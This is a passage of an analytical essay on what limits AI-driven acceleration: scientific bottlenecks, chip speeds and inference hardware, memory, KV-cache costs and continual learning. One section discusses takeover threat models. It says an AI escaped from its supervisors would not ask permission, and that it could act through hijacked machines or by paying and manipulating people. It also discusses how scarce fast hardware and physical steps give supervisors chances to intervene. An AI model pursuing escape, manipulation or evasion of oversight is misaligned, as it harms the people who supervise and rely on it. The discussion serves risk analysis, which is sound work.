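*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that a computer can support. The limits include physical evidence, but also choosing what to work on, checking results, trust, and institutions with the authority to decide and answer for their decisions. Making any of these faster requires people to change how they work.

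In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But their central claim is that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the pace of progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects without acting as independent superintelligent beings.

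Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They do not treat this delay as fixed, and ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

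Kapoor and colleagues link to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the view that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, which is a little unfair because the essay includes institutions in its own list of limits. They and Amodei disagree mainly about how quickly the obstacles could be overcome. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Treatments that work very well are approved much sooner, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were, in nine months. If he is right, better drugs would remove part of the delay without any reform of the regulator. But a single example from a pandemic is limited evidence for what would happen in ordinary times.

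The argument that institutions will slow AI down is more convincing about medicine and the economy than about control. A company needs permission to sell a drug, but a system that has escaped its supervisors does not ask for permission. Institutions therefore offer the least protection in the case that supervisors fear most. Amodei acknowledges this when he introduces the limit, writing that an AI system that shared human values would not want to break laws or harm people, and that one that did not share them would be a different kind of danger.

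### Ways round the bottlenecks

Amodei expects the slow parts of a project to hold back a capable AI system at first, but he expects the system to increasingly find ways around them. It might develop a test on cells that replaces a test on animals, build an instrument that collects missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials. Some of his readers think he gives the obstacles too much weight. In a LessWrong discussion titled *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, when AI would put more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another argues that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster.

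Small improvements to the slow part of a project have large effects once thinking is fast. In the 100-day project, if the laboratory work took five days instead of ten, the overall speed-up would double from 10 times to 20 times. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts the maximum speed-up at about 100 times for cognitive tasks such as designing experiments, and about 25 times for physical work with robotic laboratories. A project with nine parts thinking to one part laboratory work would then go about 77 times faster. These figures are ceilings for the most capable AI the study considers, not forecasts. The study also allows for a hundredfold speed-up in ethics approval and permits, but only if institutions adapt.

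Each way round has its own limits:

- **Simulation** works where people already understand the system well enough to model it. To check a simulation of a poorly understood organism, researchers need the very experiments they hoped to avoid.
- **Parallel experiments** help when the questions are independent. Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology are, perhaps most of them, but ten simultaneous trials cannot replace ten in which each depends on the last.
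- **Outside laboratories** can sell experiments as a service that software orders directly, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes. This gives an AI system access to equipment without making cells grow any faster.

Copying AI researchers is a good way to address a shortage of researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start extra copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. Genewein and colleagues add that the copies would still need to run experiments and collect data.

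The reply is therefore strong where the obstacle is a shortage of ideas, labour or equipment, but weak where a process simply takes time. Laboratory science need not stay limited to a tenfold speed-up, because better methods can shorten the slow steps. But a 10,000-fold speed-up would require almost everything outside the computer to become thousands of times faster too, and none of the proposed workarounds comes close to achieving that.

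### Why a limited advantage can still be dangerous

Amodei thinks powerful AI could be dangerous despite these limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks an AI "country" of this kind would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He does not think this is inevitable or even probable, and he thinks people have good odds of managing the risk if they act decisively and carefully.

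Amodei argues that such a system could act in the physical world without a body by taking control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speeding up research on robots, or paying and manipulating people to act for it. People already do a lot for others they have never met. He also lists software design and cyber operations among the things the system could work on. The physical world would slow these down least because they are largely digital.

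Even a tenfold speed advantage would give the system the equivalent of ten months to prepare while a committee spent one month agreeing on a response, but physical bottlenecks give supervisors some chances to intervene. A system that needs a laboratory, a factory or a shipment of chips has to wait for it, and people can inspect and refuse the order in the meantime. They lose that chance if the system can do without the physical step, or if the people who handle the order do not know what it is for.

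## Does faster hardware make for faster thought?

The 10,000-fold estimate starts from the ratio between a chip's clock speed and a neuron's firing rate. Critics object that no AI system finishes anything useful in one clock cycle. Since 2024, specialized hardware has produced text far faster than the critics' figures for ordinary chips, but the fastest system runs a small, rather weak model.

### From clock ticks to tokens

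*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) quantifies the objection using Nvidia's A100 chip. The chip's clock ran at 1.41 gigahertz, so a tick lasted about 0.7 nanoseconds. Reaching the nearest memory on the chip took about 30 ticks, and reaching the next level of memory took 200 to 350.

The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of weights by the numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. Even the smallest matrix multiplication took the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 clock ticks. One big enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy took at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

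A model has to do many of these in a row. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications in each:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens a second for any one user, and the clock ticks 28 million times for each token.

Erdil also compared computing power. A common estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the chip that followed the A100, does about as many, but it draws 700 watts and the brain only 20. The best models of 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a computer as powerful as the brain could in principle write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more in parallel. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about ticks, because estimates of the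 brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

Each multiplication takes 100 microseconds when the chip is run efficiently, but the chip can run faster. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second. To reach that speed, an operator would have to split every large multiplication among many chips, which adds its own delays, and leave most of the arithmetic units idle. The limit of 50 tokens a second was therefore partly economic.

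### The replies

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied that the brain has separate wiring for each connection, while a GPU (the general-purpose chip that runs most AI) passes all of a model's weights through the same arithmetic units. By the engineer's count, an H100 has about 560,000 of these units. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon to give each weight its own unit.

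The engineer first estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times as fast as the brain, assuming one tick per layer. The engineer later allowed about ten ticks per layer, which reduces the advantage to between 100,000 and 200,000 times at an H100's clock speed. At an H100's power consumption, the machine would draw about 217 megawatts, enough for a large data centre, to run one very fast copy of one model. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon earns much more when many users share it.

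Another commenter pointed to chips that keep the weights beside the arithmetic units. Such a chip can respond much sooner than a GPU without doing much more arithmetic per second, because it spends less time moving data. The AI industry has since adopted this approach.

Another reply compared the heat given off by a desktop processor, about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of silicon, with the brain's, about 0.01. The commenter took the gap to show how much faster the brain's computations could run, once somebody knows how to write them for silicon. But the processor figure counts only a slice of silicon one millimetre thick and leaves out the cooling. It also measures how much energy a chip can use, and that energy can go to parallel work as easily as to a faster sequence of steps.

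One commenter agreed with Erdil that existing models did not think many orders of magnitude faster than people, but expected future systems to be 10 to 100 times faster. The commenter gave the example of an AI founding a company, which might research tax law, draft job advertisements and redesign a prototype at that pace whenever it did not have to wait for other people. Erdil found the claim too vague to judge, but thought that if something like it came true, it would be because of greater throughput or better software rather than shorter delays. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether clock speeds are a good reason to expect faster AI, and less about how fast AI might become.

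### Speeds since 2024

Erdil's 50 tokens a second is still about right for the standard service of a leading model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. OpenAI first offered the fast version to a small group of customers. It runs on Cerebras processors, each made from an entire silicon wafer.

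In May 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras hardware at 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cerebras (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service running on GPUs and 23 times as fast as the median provider. The model is easier to run than its size suggests because it uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, but it still occupies about 20 wafer systems, according to VentureBeat (2026).

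In October, Cerebras gave a higher range of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models with several trillion weights (Chieng, 2026, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*). This range is the company's own and comes without a measurement of a particular model.

Smaller models run faster still. In his public log of model speeds, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) records more than 1,200 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model from OpenAI, and 17,000 for Llama 3.1 8B on a chip that the start-up Taalas built for that one model.

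GPT-5.6 Sol writes 750 tokens a second, which is about 560 words, assuming three quarters of a word per token. That is about 140 times faster than a person reading four words a second.

| System | Date | Tokens per second | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for a large model on GPUs | 2024 | 50 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | February 2026 | 17,000 | 3,200 |
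| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | 1,200 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | May 2026 | 981 | 184 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 | 141 |
| Models with several trillion weights, Cerebras's stated range | October 2026 | 1,000 to 2,000+ | 188 to 375+ |

Some of the progress came from software. Willison noted that Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at 2,000 by the end of October, too soon for a new generation of chips to explain the increase.

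Software can also let a model write more than one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and fills in many of them on each pass, so it might finish in ten passes. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion reached 857 tokens a second when Willison tried it in May 2025. Google compared its quality with that of one of its cheapest models, so it is not yet clear whether diffusion can speed up the most difficult reasoning. But Gemini Diffusion's speed does show that part of the delay comes from the way most models write and not from the hardware.

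### Why words per second is a poor measure of thought

Reading speed measures how quickly people take in text, not how quickly they reach conclusions. A chess master may see a good move at a glance, without words, and a mathematician may spend an afternoon on one line. At 750 tokens a second, a model takes about 13 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so a person who sees the answer at once is faster.

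Speed also trades off against quality. Erdil points out that a computer can produce random tokens arbitrarily fast, and that a model with fewer layers generates text faster but less well. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but was better at reaching good answers to hard problems. When Willison asked both GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the full-sized GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the smaller Spark model finished much sooner, but the full-sized model drew a much better pelican. The fastest system in the table runs a small model from July 2024, so its speed of 17,000 tokens a second doesn't make it the most capable system there.

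Output speed accounts for only part of a user's wait. Artificial Analysis also timed Kimi K2.6 on a 10,000-token request that called for a 500-token answer. The full response took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. At Cerebras's 981 tokens a second, the model needed half a second to write the answer and spent the other five seconds reading the request and reasoning about it.

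A better comparison is how long a person and a machine take to reach the same result. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Garry Kasparov's level. A program on a home computer examined far more positions per second than any grandmaster, but it could have matched a top player only with vastly more time for each move, if at all. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, since the home computer would have run out of memory and people also play better when they have longer to think.

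One participant in the same discussion estimated that the models of 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people on tasks both could do, which are the only tasks where their speeds can be compared.

### What limits a group of chips

Erdil's 2025 model of speed and cost, published by the research group Epoch AI, quantifies the delays that stop extra GPUs from producing a much faster mind. It divides the time for each token into four parts: arithmetic, reading the weights from memory, sending data between chips, and a fixed delay for each operation, however little data it involves. As an example of the fixed delay, Erdil notes that on a machine with eight H100s, one common method of combining the chips' results takes 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte.

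A simplified version of the model covers short texts and a network of unlimited capacity. For a model with L layers and W bytes of weights, running on N chips that each read B bytes a second,

time per token = L × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

The first term is the time the chips spend waiting for one another, with four exchanges per layer, and the second is the time they spend reading weights. The table applies the formula to a model with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, running on H100s that each read 3.3 terabytes a second.

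| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Waiting for other chips (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 159 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, though even at that number the chips spend more time waiting than reading. With four times as many chips, it would run a third slower.

With the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to L^(2/3) × (W/B)^(1/3). Bigger models usually have more layers, and if L grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, the exponents on model size add up to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Speed is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size. A model with 70 billion weights is 8.75 times as large as one with 8 billion, and the square root of 8.75 is about 3. If the small model writes 400 tokens a second, the large one should write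 about 135.

Erdil reports that the fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran a model of that size at about 150. Google's PaLM models fit the rule even more closely, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

The second rule is that speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. The 2026 processor that Ma and Patterson describe reads its memory about five times as fast as an H100. The cube root of five is about 1.7, so the 135 tokens a second would become about 230. Cutting the delay between chips by a factor of eight would quadruple the speed, twice the gain from an eightfold increase in memory bandwidth.

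In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Erdil finds that this can double the speed without raising the cost or lowering the quality.

Extra speed is expensive. Erdil calculates that without the fixed delays, every doubling of the cost per token would let an operator quadruple a model's speed. But in February 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic charged six times the price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast. Prices include profit and reflect scarcity, so this is only a rough guide to the underlying cost.

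Providers also save money by making users share hardware, and ordinary services are slow partly because most customers would rather pay less. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

### Chips that hold the model in place

Cerebras and Taalas both avoid the GPU's limits by moving data less. A Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of fast memory next to its arithmetic units, so the weights stay in place and only intermediate results move. Chieng works through a layout in which Kimi K3, a model with about three trillion weights, would fill 59 wafers. Passing results from one wafer to the next takes roughly 2 microseconds, or about 118 microseconds for one trip through all of them. If nothing else took any time, the system could make about 8,500 passes a second. Cerebras's stated speeds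 are well below that, so the system could get faster before the links between wafers become the limit.

Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuits. Bajic, who co-founded the company, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that its first chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user. In Erdil's simplified model, H100s running a Llama model of the same size could generate at most 966, however many H100s an operator bought. The square-root and cube-root rules therefore apply to machines built from GPUs, but not necessarily to other designs.

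Taalas stored the weights at very low precision (3 and 6 bits), and Bajic acknowledges that this made the model's answers somewhat worse. The chip is also large for such a small model. *Hardwired* gives its area as 815 square millimetres and its power as about 200 watts. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips and 25 kilowatts. That is expensive for one model, but many companies could afford it.

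It is uncertain how much of this speed would remain at that size. *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which many such chips run DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second per user. That would be 2,250 times human reading speed, and DeepSeek R1 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. But a simulation can leave out delays that appear in a finished machine, so it is weaker evidence than the 17,000 tokens a second from a working chip.

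The main drawback is that the chip can run only the model it was made for, though small add-on weights allow some adjustment. Bajic says the company can turn an unfamiliar model into hardware in two months. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) adds that only two of the chip's more than 100 physical layers have to change for a new model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported in August that the large chipmaker AMD was buying the company, which suggests AMD thinks the approach has a future.

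Dependence on special hardware gives supervisors some leverage. If a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol ended up on ordinary GPUs outside its owner's control, it would run at tens of tokens a second instead of 750. The engineer who replied to Erdil drew the same conclusion and recommended tracking hardware that can run models extremely fast. Such hardware is scarce for now. A Cerebras executive told VentureBeat that the company cannot offer six other large models while it is serving Kimi K2.6.

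Fast instances may not stay scarce. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes a system in which GPUs process each request and wafers generate the response. It produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed for each user. A supervisor would then have more fast instances to oversee, but each would think at the same speed as before.

### Energy and the brain's efficiency

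The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times Landauer's minimum. By this estimate, an H100 uses about 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

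The brain may still be close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. One operation handles many bits, a switch running on the minimum possible energy makes constant errors, and sending a signal along a wire takes more energy the further it goes. Some researchers add up these energy requirements and conclude that no conventional computer could do the brain's work on much less power. Others reply that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could use less energy than this, and that optical links could reduce the energy needed to move data. Reversible computing remains largely a research idea. The two sides also have not agreed on how much computing the brain does, so nobody can say how efficient it is.

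Even a perfectly efficient brain could be slow, because Landauer's bound sets a minimum for the energy each operation takes, not for how soon the next one can begin. A machine as efficient as the brain but 10,000 times faster would draw 200 kilowatts. On the usual estimate of how much computing the brain does, a machine of that speed with the efficiency of an H100 would need 10,000 chips and 7 megawatts, 1% of the data-centre capacity that Cerebras plans. Getting the chips to work together quickly enough would then be a harder problem than supplying the energy. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than that, the machine would need 7 gigawatts, and energy would be a serious obstacle.

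### Speed and size

Sandberg points out that very fast computation has to be small, which limits the size of a machine 10,000 times faster than the brain. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain, so a signal in this machine must cross it within 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so the machine can be no more than about 30 metres across, or 20 if the signals travel through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. A machine 100 times faster than the brain could be 3 kilometres across, while one a million times faster could be at most 30 centimetres across.

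Thirty metres is enough space for 10,000 chips, but the equipment that connects them is much slower than light. In Erdil's model, a message takes about 1 microsecond between neighbouring GPUs and about 2 between wafers, which is 10 and 20 times the 100 nanoseconds available. Today's networks, rather than the speed of light, therefore rule out a 10,000-fold machine made of many chips.

Distance also caused the sharpest disagreement about dedicated circuits. Erdil calculated that a chip with 10¹⁵ arithmetic units, each the size of an H100's, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light needs over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock that kept the whole chip in step could tick only 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the 1,000 steps a second that the engineer had assumed for the brain, far short of a million times.

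The engineer answered that designers would divide the work among thousands of optically linked chips, each with its own fast clock, instead of using a single clock. Erdil replied that a token would still have to wait for its signals to arrive. Erdil is right about serial speed, because many chips with fast clocks can work on many tokens at once without finishing any one of them sooner.

Stacking the chips would shorten the distances. In layers a millimetre thick, 2 square kilometres of chips would fit into a cube less than 13 metres wide. But if the chips used as much power per unit area as an H100, the cube would give off more than a terawatt of heat, over twice the average electricity use of the United States, so its operators would have to run it far more slowly.

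### A hundredfold or ten-thousandfold advantage

A neuron that fires 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per step. If one efficient matrix multiplication on an A100 does as much as one round of firing, the machine's step takes 100 microseconds and it is 100 times faster. The 10,000-fold estimate needs a step of 1 microsecond. The number of steps matters as well:

speed advantage = (10 milliseconds ÷ time per machine step) × (steps a person needs ÷ steps the machine needs)

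Small models have already reached the 1-microsecond step. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with four multiplications in sequence, and the Taalas chip does all 128 in about 59 microseconds, or less than half a microsecond each. But the model has only 8 billion weights, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections.

A 10,000-fold speed advantage assumes that a network capable of expert thought can take a step every microsecond. To do that, the network must fit on very few chips, or the delays between chips must fall a long way. It also assumes that a machine's step achieves as much as a brain's. If a model needs 100 times as many steps as a person to solve the same problem, a machine with a 1-microsecond step is only 100 times faster overall. The 10,000-fold estimate does not establish how many steps a different kind of mind would need. In practice, somebody must also pay for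 hardware that serves a few users very fast when it could serve many at ordinary speed.

Researchers could measure how much of the hardware's speed carries over to thought by giving one instance of a model and human experts the same problems. The problems would consist almost entirely of thinking, such as finding a subtle error in a long proof, and be ones the experts can solve. Researchers would hold the model and the experts to the same standard and time them from start to finish, then repeat the test with the same model on slower and faster hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good subject because it runs at both 54 and 750 tokens a second. If the faster version finished in a fourteenth of the time, generation speed would be the limiting factor. If it finished in a third of the time, most of the extra speed would be wasted.

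*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes a race between the fast version and other models, but not people, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Suppose a test against human experts found that the model was 100 times faster at 750 tokens a second, and suppose its completion time fell in proportion to its generation speed. A model of the same quality would then need to generate 75,000 tokens a second to be 10,000 times faster than an expert. That is more than four times the speed the Taalas chip achieves with a far smaller model.

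## Is machine memory unlimited?

Bostrom expected digital minds to store far more information than people do and to retrieve it much faster. How far this holds for a language model depends on where the information is stored.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. Its working memory is the context window, the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's request and everything the model has written so far. Everything else is stored outside the model in files and databases. Software searches these for relevant passages and copies them into the context window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights when they release it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is therefore using notes from earlier chats.

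### Comparison with human memory

By January 2026, several companies offered models with context windows of one or two million tokens. Epoch AI equates a million tokens with ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel. A person can hold four or five items in working memory. Comparing these numbers directly overstates the machine's advantage, because one item in a person's working memory can be as rich as a familiar face or a chess opening. Still, hardly anybody could hold the exact wording of even one novel in mind.

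Long-term memory is harder to compare, because estimates of the human figure differ so much. Bostrom cites a figure of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, for what an adult has actually stored. Higher estimates are for what the brain's connections could hold. If each of the roughly 100 trillion connections stored one bit, the brain would have room for 12.5 terabytes, or more than 60 at five bits each. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom thought it unclear whether anyone fills their memory in an ordinary lifetime, since people take in information so slowly.

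A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies about 1.1 trillion bits, but nobody knows exactly how much of that space holds usable knowledge. If each weight holds one useful bit, the model stores 70 times as much as an adult remembers on the low estimate, but only 1/1,400 of what a brain could hold on the high one. The low estimate is the fairer comparison for facts that a person could recite, because the brain also uses its connections to walk, see and recognise voices. Transformer suggests that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. That number is a guess, but the models surely hold more than any one person.

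Storage outside the model has almost no practical limit for text. In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) calculate that if a user and a personal assistant exchange 30,000 tokens a day, a year of their conversation takes up about 49 megabytes. A one-terabyte disk would hold 20,000 years of it. It is harder to find the right passage and load it into working memory, which is far more expensive than disk storage.

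### What working memory costs

For every token in the context window, a model keeps two sets of numbers in each layer. The "key" helps later tokens find the earlier ones that matter to them, and the "value" is the information they then take. Keeping these numbers saves the computer from working them out again for each new token. Engineers call the whole store the KV cache, and Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size:

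bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A head is a part of a layer that looks for its own kind of relationship between tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, compared with four or five bytes for the same token as text. A million tokens need 328 gigabytes, which is more than twice the size of the model's weights and more than four H100 chips can hold. Separate conversations can share the weights, but each needs its own cache, so a thousand users with a million tokens each would fill the memory of about 4,100 H100s.

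A long memory also slows the model down, because the chip normally reads the whole cache for every token it writes. On the 2026 processor from the earlier speed calculation, a million-token cache would add 20 milliseconds per token and cut the speed from 117 tokens a second to 35, even if the processor had room for it. Memory and speed compete for the same hardware in today's machines, though claims about superintelligence often combine enormous amounts of both.

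Newer designs need much less memory per token. DeepSeek-V2 compresses its keys and values to about 69,000 bytes per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B uses 65,536 bytes, a fifth of the Llama figure. It uses less because only 16 of its 64 layers keep a full record of the text, while the other 48 keep a running state of fixed size. Kfir and Kfir estimate that Kimi Linear, which also combines the two kinds of layer, uses about 8,100 bytes per token plus a fixed amount per session. A state of fixed size cannot keep every token separately, so some of the saving comes from giving up an exact record.

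Operators can also store the numbers less precisely or discard some tokens. Singh reports that one method keeps about a quarter of the tokens and, on average, performs nearly as well as the full cache. But such methods fail abruptly when an answer depends on a discarded passage, which the system cannot recover.

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 how much context work experience would fill. If a model records a computer screen twice a second at 250 tokens an image, a million tokens last about half an hour, and eight months of continuous recording take ten billion. Text and inner speech take far less, about 35 million tokens a year. At Llama's 0.33 megabytes per token, a year of text would fill the memory of about 140 H100s, and the eight months of screenshots about 41,000. At Kimi Linear's rate, the text would need 4 H100s and the screenshots about 1,000. A company could therefore afford to keep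 a year of one worker's text in working memory if it used a memory-efficient design and the model could make good use of so much text.

Cost has already limited the context windows that developers offer. Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year, but in January 2026 the top of the range Transformer reported was still two million tokens, the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro had offered.

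Physics also sets a limit, though a very high one. According to the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, counting all its mass as energy, the limit is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is 10³⁰ times the million-token cache, so the price of memory chips will limit machine memory long before the bound does.

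| Memory | Bits |
|---|---|
| One user's conversations for a year, as text | 4 × 10⁸ |
| What an adult remembers, on the low estimate | 10⁹ |
| 70 billion weights of two bytes each | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Working memory for a million tokens in Llama 3 70B | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| 100 trillion brain connections at one to five bits each | 1 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bekenstein bound for a 1 kg sphere of 10 cm radius | 2.6 × 10⁴² |

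### How well models use a long context

A model may accept a million tokens and still fail to use them. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long logs of a guessing game. The player searches a database and tries to guess a hidden Pokémon, and after each wrong guess the game shows which attributes match. A program generated the logs, joining games together to produce lengths from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Language models then answered questions about the logs, such as how often a value had appeared or which item fitted every clue. In half of the settings, codes replaced all the names so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about Pokémon in training.

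Grok-4.1, the only model that Fang and colleagues ran at two million tokens, still averaged above 50 out of 100 at that length. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40, GPT-4.1 scored below 30, and the open-weight models scored almost nothing. When codes replaced the names, nearly every model failed to find the item that matched all the clues, even in the shorter logs.

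The total length of a log mattered less than how much of it a question required. With logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68% of questions correctly when the evidence was spread over about 540 tokens. Its accuracy was 47% at about 2,000 tokens, 36% at 3,000 and 25% at 11,400. These are averages for different types of question, so something other than the spread of the evidence may explain part of the decline. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results show that a model can fail to combine the facts it needs even when they are all in its context window.

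### Long texts and long chains of steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether agents fail at long jobs because the text gets long or because each step depends on the ones before. Nine models did simple tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. They did the same tasks in three formats. In the first, the instructions arrived one at a time and the model could see the whole history. In the second, the model saw only recent turns and a short record of the current state. In the third, all the instructions came in a single message.

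Shortening the history made the decline steeper, which suggests that long text was not the problem. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. With everything in one message, success declined at roughly the same rate as with the full history, but from a lower starting point.

Mittal's explanation is that errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability r and the job needs all H steps to succeed, the chance of finishing is r^H. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 90% of the time. On this account, better reliability helps more with long jobs than a bigger context window does.

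Mittal also had the models use a search tool to follow a hidden chain of links. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded at two and four steps, but succeeded 67% of the time at eight and 27% at sixteen. Qwen2.5-7B, however, did better at sixteen steps (33%) than at four (7%), which compounding errors cannot explain.

The comparison between formats is the most useful part of the study. The study's forecasts for longer jobs are unreliable. Mittal derives a 42% success rate at eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The tasks were also far too short to test what happens at a million tokens, and shortening the history may have removed reasoning that the model still needed. All nine models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

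### Why new learning destroys old knowledge

Since a context window fills up, an alternative is to train a model's experiences into its weights. But the same weights serve many pieces of knowledge. Training on new material adjusts them to fit that material, and nothing keeps them at the values the old knowledge needed. Researchers described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989.

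People forget too, but usually gradually. *Transformer* attributes the difference to the brain's two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Standard language models have no counterpart to the hippocampus.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it gets cold. They trained a model with four billion weights on 20 of these facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. When they taught every fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact written into its prompt,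 but that test was graded more leniently, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.

How well the model remembered an old fact depended on how O'Neill and colleagues taught it later ones. In another experiment, they taught it one fact followed by ten others. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when they taught the later ten with repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. The model was small, and larger ones may behave differently, but a new employee learns more than 20 facts on the first morning and still remembers most of them at midday.

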